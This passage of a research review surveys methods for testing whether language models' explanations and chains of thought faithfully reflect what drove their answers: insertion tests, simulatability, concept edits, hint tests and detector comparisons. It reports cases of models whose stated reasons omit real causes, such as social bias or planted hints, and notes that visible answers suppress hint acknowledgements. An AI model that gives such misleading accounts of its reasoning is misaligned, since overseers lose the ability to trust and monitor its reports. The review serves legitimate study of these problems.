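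Even so, these tests show what a model can do with a chain, not necessarily what it did originally. A model might follow a contradictory chain because it defers to any reasoning in its prompt, even if it relied on the question when the two agreed. Mediation analysis has the advantage of using chains the model wrote itself, and the unlearning test can weaken the knowledge behind the direct route. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. It identifies concepts that are active inside the model in both cases, removes them while the model answers directly, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall suggests that the chain and the direct answer share a basis, in which case the chain could accurately describe the label's cause even if the model did not need it to reach the label.

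Some models can also work through intermediate steps internally without writing them down, and Na cites research in which such models kept the benefits of a written chain of reasoning without producing one. Corruption tests change only the written text, so such a model could have reasoned internally even if its label stays the same. If the label does change, some of the reasoning may still have been missing from the text.

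## Do the stated reasons predict the label when the input changes?

A rationale that gives the basis for a label also implies the label for a slightly different input. If a guardrail calls the killed-process question "safe" because a process is a running program, replacing "process" with "neighbour" should change the label, but replacing "won't stop" with "has frozen" should not. A counterfactual edit test makes changes like these and checks whether the label responds as the rationale predicts.

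Unlike corruption tests, which edit the chain of thought, these tests can also assess post-hoc explanations.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a simple version:

1. Record the model's label for an input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase that makes the label change.
3. Check whether the new explanation contains any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

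In one example, the model had to decide how a description of a man in a black suit related to the phrase "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral" because not all men are tall. After the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", it answered "contradiction", but its explanation was still about height: "A man is not a tall person."

The researchers trained T5 to label and explain items from e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a task of spotting which of two sentences violates common sense. A second T5 model proposed insertions, and the researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The ranges in this table cover four ways of training the model:

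| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the label | Of these, items where the explanation omitted it | Failures as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures do not estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the test tries many insertions on each item and counts the item as unfaithful after a single failure. Trying more insertions would probably raise the rates. A manual check of 800 test items found no missed paraphrases, so they did not inflate the rates.

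Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanations. In one ComVE item, the model correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favour of "Giraffes have long necks", and explained that monkeys have short necks. The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with that explanation, and the model rejected "Monkeys have short necks", its own stated reason. Such reversals occurred in 23 to 40% of ComVE items. The rate on e-SNLI was 8 to 10%, but the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

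### Comparing mentions with the size of the change

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found two weaknesses in the insertion test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model can pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which mentions every inserted word but doesn't show which ones mattered. The test also measures only whether the top label changes, so a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count while one from 1% to 49% does not.

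Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The influence of an edit is the total shift in the label probabilities, where P and Q are the probabilities before and after it:

I = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Let M equal 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. The score is the correlation between the two over many edits, with Ī and M̄ for the averages:

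CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) ÷ (√Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² × √Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²)

In this invented example, two guardrails each give the killed-process question an 85% probability of being safe, and respond to four edits in the same way:

| Inserted word | Probability of "safe" | Influence | Guardrail A mentions it | Guardrail B mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secretly (kill) | 0.15 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| human (process) | 0.35 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
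| frozen (process) | 0.95 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| slowly (kill) | 0.75 | 0.10 | No | No |

Both guardrails pass the insertion test because they mention the two words that flipped the label. Guardrail A's CCT score is 0.50 ÷ (0.52 × 1.00), or about 0.96. Guardrail B also mentions a word that hardly affected the label, so its score is 0.25 ÷ (0.52 × 0.87), or about 0.56. A guardrail that always repeated the whole prompt would get no credit, because it would mention every word regardless of how much that word influenced the label.

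The two tests gave different pictures of Llama-2-70B when it wrote its label first:

| Dataset | Explanation omitted a word that changed the label | CCT score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA does best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. Explanations for ECQA tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had an effect. Writing the explanation before the label did not consistently help, since it lowered the CCT score on e-SNLI to 0.304 but raised it on ComVE to 0.238.

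### Long explanations and larger models

The correlation can also favour short explanations simply because they mention fewer of the inserted words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models and found that random insertions seldom change a label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's label. When so few insertions change the label, the correlation depends mostly on how often explanations mention words that had no effect.

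The invented figures below show the consequence. The correlations here use a simpler version of the score that records only whether the label changed. This version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score and does not need label probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

| Explanations | Mention words that changed the label | Mention other words | Correlation if 1.4% of edits change the label | Correlation if 50% do |
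|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Short | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The short explanations score twice as high as the long ones when few edits matter, but slightly lower when half the edits do, even though the explanations are the same. The ranking therefore depends partly on which words the researchers inserted.

Siegel and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this. They prompt a model for explanations in five ways, four with length instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no length instruction. For each prompt, they plot how often the explanations mention influential words against how often they mention other words. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they perfectly separate influential words from the rest.

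Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models often depended less on their chains of thought. The two findings are compatible because a model can describe the basis of its label without needing the description to reach it. Siegel and colleagues caution that their questions tested common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people find plausible. The trend may not hold where a model has learned to rely on something people would object to, such as an applicant's religion.

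### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its answers to new questions, which they call counterfactual simulatability. They used this test because checking an explanation for a word does not show whether a reader would understand the word's role. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

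A language model writes the related questions, and people decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. The researchers then calculate two scores:

- precision = implied answers that match the model's actual answers ÷ all implied answers
- generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions, so "Humans do not consume meat" scores higher than "Muslims do not consume pork". New questions also reduce the label leakage that leakage-adjusted simulatability corrects for, because an explanation that restates the original answer does not reveal the answer to a new question.

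On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations overall. When the researchers made models argue for the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure responds to bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

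A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation. Someone who expects GPT-4 to be right could often predict its answer from their own knowledge. The reader's knowledge can also make an explanation fail the test even when the model's answers are consistent with it. For example, if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly classes pigs as herbivores, it would answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores would predict the opposite answer, and the test would count that prediction as wrong.

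### Asking the model to edit its own input

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) has the model edit the input itself. In one example, Llama-2-70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The user asks it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and the model replaces "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier request can't influence the label. The model accepts the candidate, so the explanation passes the test.

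They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Counterfactual: the model edits the text to get a different label, and passes if it then gives that label.
- Important words: the model lists the words it needs to choose a label, the researchers blank them out, and it passes if it can no longer classify the text.
- Redaction: the model blanks out the important words itself, with the same condition for passing.

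Results varied by model, task and type of explanation. Llama-2-70B's counterfactual edits worked consistently only on film reviews. Its lists of important words worked only for judging whether one text implies another and for answering simple questions about where a character is.

These checks are easy to score because nobody has to interpret free text. But a model could pass the redaction test by blanking out everything, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A model could also pass the counterfactual test without knowing how it chose the original label. Replacing "excellent" with "awful" turns a good review into a bad one and will change almost any classifier's label, and a model needs only general knowledge of reviews to make that edit. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model would pass if it imitated human behaviour well enough.

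*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three formats to study training. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations that pass faithfulness tests make better examples in a prompt. The researchers gave each of four models six worked examples with explanations the model had written itself. One of their tests adapts Madsen and colleagues' method. The model rewrites its explanation to support another label, then answers the original question with the rewritten explanation in the prompt. Because this changes the rationale and not the input, it is closer to a corruption test.

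Compared with choosing examples at random, choosing those whose explanations scored best on this test raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, and choosing those whose explanations scored worst lowered it by 4.1 points. But almost all of the loss came from one set of mathematics problems. On the other five datasets, which are closer to classification, the worst-scoring explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points and the best-scoring ones by 1.1.

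The study is also weak evidence about faithfulness because the explanations in its worked examples were for labels the model had not originally given. All the examples were questions the model had got wrong, and Dhaini and colleagues had it write new explanations for the correct labels.

### Measuring the effect of whole concepts

A rationale usually refers to concepts such as age or experience, which may span several words. Matton and colleagues therefore change one concept at a time. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

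Their full method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with a chain of thought.
3. The researchers calculate each concept's effect from how far the edits shift the model's answers.
4. They calculate its implied effect, which is the share of rationales that treat the concept as a reason.
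5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question.

If P(y) is the probability of an answer to the original question and Q(y) its probability after an edit, the effect is:

effect = average over edits of Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) ÷ P(y)]

The measured effect of an edit is zero when the answers stay the same. Each question has only a few concepts, so the researchers use a statistical model that combines information from similar questions.

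One question came from a test of social bias. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man checks the oven. Which of them is generally incompetent? These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of rationales citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
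| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation for these three rows is −0.50. After the statistical model accounts for other questions, the score is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The actions were just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to GPT-4o's caution. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. A guardrail could give a similarly misleading rationale, citing the content of a request when the mention of a group had triggered the label.

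GPT-3.5 also showed a bias. It was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when the question described him as rich, but its rationales did not mention income. Across the bias questions, both GPT models' rationales consistently cited what people did and left out who they were, regardless of which had affected the answer.

The researchers also used questions about patients from medical licensing exams. The table gives the overall scores, with 90% intervals:

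| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

In one medical case, a young woman collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment the most, but Claude never mentioned it in its rationales. It almost always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

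Each score is based on only 30 questions and the intervals overlap, so the results do not establish a ranking of the models. The models are also all old now. The average does not distinguish between kinds of omission. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the bias questions, but its rationales hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's rationales more often hid the effect of safety training.

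### Evidence from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as hints stop changing models' answers, and that researchers should measure what explanations reveal. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven tasks, each with two possible labels. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting income and choosing whom a self-driving car should spare.

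For each case, they found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two attributes. Five other language models then predicted how the model under test would label the second case. They saw its label for the first case, and made one prediction with its explanation and one without. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

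If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they provide 10 of the 30 points of possible improvement, so NSG is 33%. NSG therefore accounts for accuracy without explanations, a baseline that Chen and colleagues' precision score lacks.

The explanations helped predict every model's labels on changed inputs. Across models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in prediction accuracy. Across tasks, it was highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 42.8%, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Larger Qwen 3 models had better explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

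Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong label. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men, although the principle implied that it would stay on course again.

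An explanation might help only because it gives the predictor useful background, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had chosen the same label:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
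| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful than the other model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations provided 88 to 95% of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore comes from what a capable model would write to defend the label, and only 2 to 4 points are specific to the model that chose it. Even those points could arise without introspection, because the same training shapes a model's labels and its explanations.

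People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to edited StrategyQA questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 answers in 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Convincing details sometimes led participants to abandon correct predictions.

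In the same study, language models acting as observers gained far more than people did, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The language model's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. Gains measured with language models, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, may therefore overstate how much an explanation helps a person.

### Problems with the edits

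Random insertions often produce unnatural sentences, and a model's response to these may be a poor guide to how it labels ordinary ones. Siegel and colleagues initially kept the 20% of insertions that a language model rated most natural, but many were still odd, so they later kept only 5%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write coherent insertions instead. Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by using real records, but this works best for data in tables. To test a guardrail, someone would have to collect or write pairs of realistic prompts.

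A natural edit can also change the label by changing how the model interprets other words. In one example from Siegel and colleagues, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B first answered that this was unclear, because he might be sweeping inside. After the edit described the building as "greyish", the model answered that he was outdoors, because he was sweeping the ground. The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "greyish". But the word may have led the model to treat the scene as viewed from outside the building, and so to interpret the sweeping differently. If so, the explanation gives the immediate reason for the label but omits what prompted that reason, much like the incomplete rationales that Zaman and Srivastava describe.

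Atanasova and colleagues accept that an edit may shift a model's attention to other parts of the input, but they expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the edit anyway. That demand is reasonable when the inserted word is "religious" or "female", but less so for a word like "greyish", which few readers would recognise as a reason even if it appeared in the explanation. Matton and colleagues add that the insertion test assesses the explanation of the edited input, which may be less faithful than the explanation of the original.

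Labels and explanations can also change between runs even when the input stays the same, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence. Always choosing the most probable next token, as Siegel and colleagues do, reduces this variation but ignores how the model behaves in normal use. Repeated runs are better, and Mayne and colleagues used them to calculate that even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most common label for every case could reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains some but not most of the shortfall.

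As Parcalabescu and Frank's objection implies, an edit test can also miss a cause that none of the edits change, such as the "trusted user" tag. Real records do not solve this, because they vary only in the attributes that someone recorded. Researchers who suspect a particular influence still have to add or remove it themselves.

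## Do the measures agree with one another?

Two researchers can run a hint test on the same transcripts and report different results, because they may disagree about whether a rationale acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic detectors to the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open-weight reasoning models. In every case, a hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Each detector counted a chain as faithful if it found an acknowledgment of the hint.

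| Detector | How it works | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Search plus panel | Accepts every keyword match and has three language models vote on the other chains | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reads every chain and judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The keyword figure is less certain than the other two, because Young's separate keyword rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82%.

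Most disagreements arise because the keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet also requires the chain to present the hint as a reason. Typically, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this chain because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because the chain presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Sonnet can also accept chains that the keyword search rejects. In one chain, the model wrote that D fitted "the expected format", and Sonnet classified this as a reference to the metadata hint, although the chain contained none of the keywords.

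Young considers both standards defensible. Sonnet's standard is closer to faithfulness, because the hint did change these answers, so a chain of thought that attributes them to independent analysis is probably wrong about the reason. A mention is enough if the monitoring is only meant to check whether a reader would learn of the hint.

The data come from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which used 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Much of the gap between 82.6% and 69.7% probably arises because chains with a keyword match never reached the panel. Different grading instructions don't explain the gap, since the panel and Sonnet both received instructions to check whether the hint was "load-bearing".

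With Sonnet as the detector, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. The detector is one possible reason for the difference, but Young's hints were also more explicit, and the provider may have served a different version of the model. Still, changing only the detector raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 74.8% to 94.8%.

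The result also depends on which text the detector checks. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' hidden reasoning chains and 28.6% of their visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Cohen's kappa for the professor hint

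If two detectors both accept most chains, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 when the detectors always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. These are Young's counts for hints that gave a professor's opinion:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful | Total |
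|---|---|---|---|
| **Search plus panel: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| **Search plus panel: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| **Total** | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

- observed agreement = (1,095 + 54) ÷ 2,034 = 0.565
- expected agreement = (1,978 × 1,097 + 56 × 937) ÷ 2,034² = 0.537
- kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The kappa between the two detectors is only 0.06, mainly because Sonnet applies a much stricter standard. Sonnet accepts 54% of the chains, while the search and panel accept 97%, and with acceptance rates that far apart kappa cannot exceed 0.064. Sonnet also rejected 54 of the 56 chains that the search and panel rejected, so the low kappa does not mean that the detectors have almost nothing in common.

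Hints about an automatic grading system show the opposite pattern. The overall rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the detectors disagree on 543 of 2,829 chains (kappa 0.42). Sonnet rejected 313 chains that the other detector accepted and accepted 230 that the other rejected, so most of the disagreements cancel out in the totals. Similar rates are weak evidence that two detectors agree about individual cases.

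Sonnet is stricter with some models than with others, so it changes their order as well as their rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by search plus panel (98.9%) but seventh by Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The rankings are stable only at the extremes, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale comes first or second by both detectors, and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last by both.

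### Agreement between different kinds of test

Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their comparison of measures because the results depend heavily on how researchers identify a mention of the hint. Tests that measure a change in the label avoid this problem, and the scoring formula seems to matter less for them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same interventions in three ways, and every pair of scores correlated at 0.67 or higher. Scores based on changes in an answer's probability and in its log probability ranked the responses almost identically.

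Agreement is much weaker between tests that intervene in different ways. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compared its own measure, which removes concepts inside the model, with older measures. The correlation was about 0.10 with corruption tests, 0.25 with the unlearning test and 0.30 with a score based on tracing the model's internal circuits. The comparison used only one model and one question set. The paper describes low correlations as expected and as a sign that its measure captures something the others miss. But the correlations would also be low if some of the measures recorded mostly noise.

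Even the corruption tests sometimes disagree. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one of them, scores on the others rose in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the test that adds mistakes lowered scores on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases. This is probably because a model passes the mistakes test by changing its label when the chain changes, but passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its label when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to any change will do better on the first test and worse on the second.

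### Checking measures against a planted reason

Two measures can agree because they share a fault, so agreement does not show that either is valid. The 2025 benchmark by Zaman and Srivastava, on which CC-SHAP mostly scored close to guessing, instead tests measures on explanations whose faithfulness the researchers already know:

1. Choose a question, such as how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2.
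2. Edit the model so that it treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. The answer is still 2, but for a different reason.
3. Write two explanations. The one that counts the countertop and the kiwifruit is now faithful, and the one that counts the grape and the kiwifruit is not.
4. Check which explanation the measure scores higher.

The result is the measure's diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which it prefers the faithful explanation. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, followed by Gemma-2-9B:

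| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
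| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Only the filler-token test, scored by how far the answer's probability falls, did significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. When Zaman and Srivastava instead counted only whether Qwen's answer changed, the test's score on fact-checking dropped from 0.828 to 0.500, and the test did no better than guessing on the other tasks. Both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so a yes-or-no test probably gives them the same score most of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's later study of chains that omit a hint used this weaker yes-or-no version.

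Small details of how the text was corrupted also affected the scores. The researchers' standard filler-token test replaces every character with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots gave better results on every task except counting, where scores hardly changed. Early answering keeps the first third of the characters and often stops mid-sentence. Cutting the text at more natural points brought the two models' scores closer together on every task except analogies. These tests therefore partly measure how a model reacts to strange text.

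The benchmark depends on the edits working. To check them, the researchers compared how likely each explanation was under the edited model, since the faithful one should be more likely. It was more likely in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy results, which include the highest and lowest scores for CC-SHAP, therefore mean little.

The fact-checking results have a different problem. Choosing the less surprising explanation would have identified the faithful one almost every time, more often than any of the measures did. The filler-token test may have succeeded because only one explanation fitted the planted facts, without detecting whether the model used either explanation.

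The method also cannot assess counterfactual edit tests or hint tests, because both require the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, and the benchmark supplies the explanations instead.

Researchers have also obtained known answers in other ways. *LIBERTy* generates texts such as CVs from an explicit causal model, so that researchers can change one concept and carry the change through to everything it affects. So far it has been used to test methods of explaining labels, not measures of faithfulness. Jia and colleagues ranked models by how often the models mention hints, and checked whether their own measures gave the same ranking. They found that one measure, based on blocking attention, was unreliable by itself. But this check uses hint mentions as its standard, which Zaman and Srivastava reject.

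### Checking measures against human labels

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used human judgement as the standard instead. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain in three rounds:

1. Working separately, they marked the chain as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain and recorded their confidence. If they considered it unfaithful, they also gave a reason and the steps at fault.
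2. They discussed the cases on which they disagreed or had low confidence.
3. They checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle.

The experts' final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. This reflects the consensus they reached through discussion, not how often two people would agree independently. The experts judged about a third of the chains unfaithful, including 52% of those with a wrong answer and 23% of those with a correct one.

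Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods, two of which are baselines. One baseline guesses at random and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is. This table gives each method's F1 score for detecting unfaithful chains, averaged over the four subjects:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
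| Perplexity | 37 | 37 | – | – |
| Adding mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Early answering | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Removing steps | 40 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| Paraphrasing | 45 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 36 | 40 | 34 | 25 |
| Tracking the answer's probability | 51 | 43 | – | – |
| Information gained from each step | 30 | 45 | – | – |
| Language model judges each step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
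| Language model judges the whole chain | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

Language models that read the reasoning chain usually came closest to the experts' labels. Several other methods did little better than random guessing, and some did worse.

Shen and colleagues conclude that unfaithful chains are harder to detect in stronger models, which write more convincing but misleading reasoning. But part of the fall in F1 comes from the stronger models having fewer unfaithful chains, which tends to lower any detector's score. If a share p of the chains is unfaithful, a method that flags half of all chains at random has an expected F1 of p ÷ (p + 0.5), which is 0.40 when a third of the chains are unfaithful and 0.23 when 15% are.

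Comparing the judges with random guessing partly corrects for this. The best judge beat guessing by 34 points on Llama, 31 on Qwen, 32 on GPT-4o-mini and 24 on Gemini. Gemini's chains seem harder to assess, but the margin over guessing shows little sign of declining steadily as models improve.

The same correction also supports their conclusion that detection is harder on questions that depend on specialist or factual knowledge. The best judge beat guessing by 34 to 36 points on algebra and logic, but by only 23 to 27 on biology and misconceptions. In algebra, each step usually depends on the one before, so inserting a mistake is likely to affect the answer. But a model may answer a factual question from a single remembered fact, in which case changing the other sentences doesn't affect the answer. Errors in specialist knowledge are also harder for a reader to notice.

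### Can annotators see faithfulness in a text?

The experts saw only the question, the reasoning chain and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's real reasoning can't be observed, so they use visible signs in the text instead. The most common sign was skipping a necessary step, and the second most common was arguing at length for the chosen option while neglecting the others.

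Many of these signs concern support more than faithfulness. The experts classed 58% of the unfaithful chains as "spurious reasoning", which covers gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. But when a step is missing from the text, the model may have skipped it in its computation too, or worked it out without writing it down. The experts classed most of the rest as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then justifies it. Post-hoc reasoning concerns the order of events inside the model, and the text alone gives only weak evidence of that order.

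Some of the experts' labels are questionable even as judgements of the text. In one example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it was never an abbreviation. The experts marked this as unfaithful because they said the model had reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the Greek origin.

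The judge's prompt defines unfaithfulness in nearly the same terms as the experts' instructions, and the judge and the experts read the same text, which weakens the result in favour of judge models. Their agreement shows that a language model can apply the experts' criteria, but not that either the judge or the experts can identify what caused an answer. A test that intervenes in the reasoning chain could identify the cause more accurately and still score poorly against the experts' labels.

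Sun and colleagues, like Jacovi and Goldberg before them, go slightly too far in doubting that people can assess faithfulness at all while the model's computation remains opaque. When a chain argues for one answer and the model gives another, a reader has good evidence that the stated reasons do not fully account for the label. But a coherent chain that omits what caused the label can look just like a faithful one, so human labels of "faithful" are weaker evidence than labels of "unfaithful".

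Researchers could measure this weakness by giving annotators chains with a planted cause, without telling them which chains those were. The share of planted causes the annotators missed would show how far to trust their labels on ordinary chains.

### The main measures compared

In this table, a pass is a result that counts in the rationale's favour. For most corruption tests and the unlearning test, that result is a changed label. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another to find which states affect the output.

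| Measure | What it changes | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Adds a cue to the input | Labels and rationales | The rationale mentions an influence that researchers know about | Other influences, and whether the stated steps mattered |
| Corruption test | The text of the chain | Ability to insert a chain before the label | The label responds to the chain | Whether the chain discloses what shaped it |
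| Mediation analysis | Swaps the question and the chain separately | Label probabilities, and ability to insert a chain | A cue affects the label through the chain | Whether the reasons or a stated answer had the effect |
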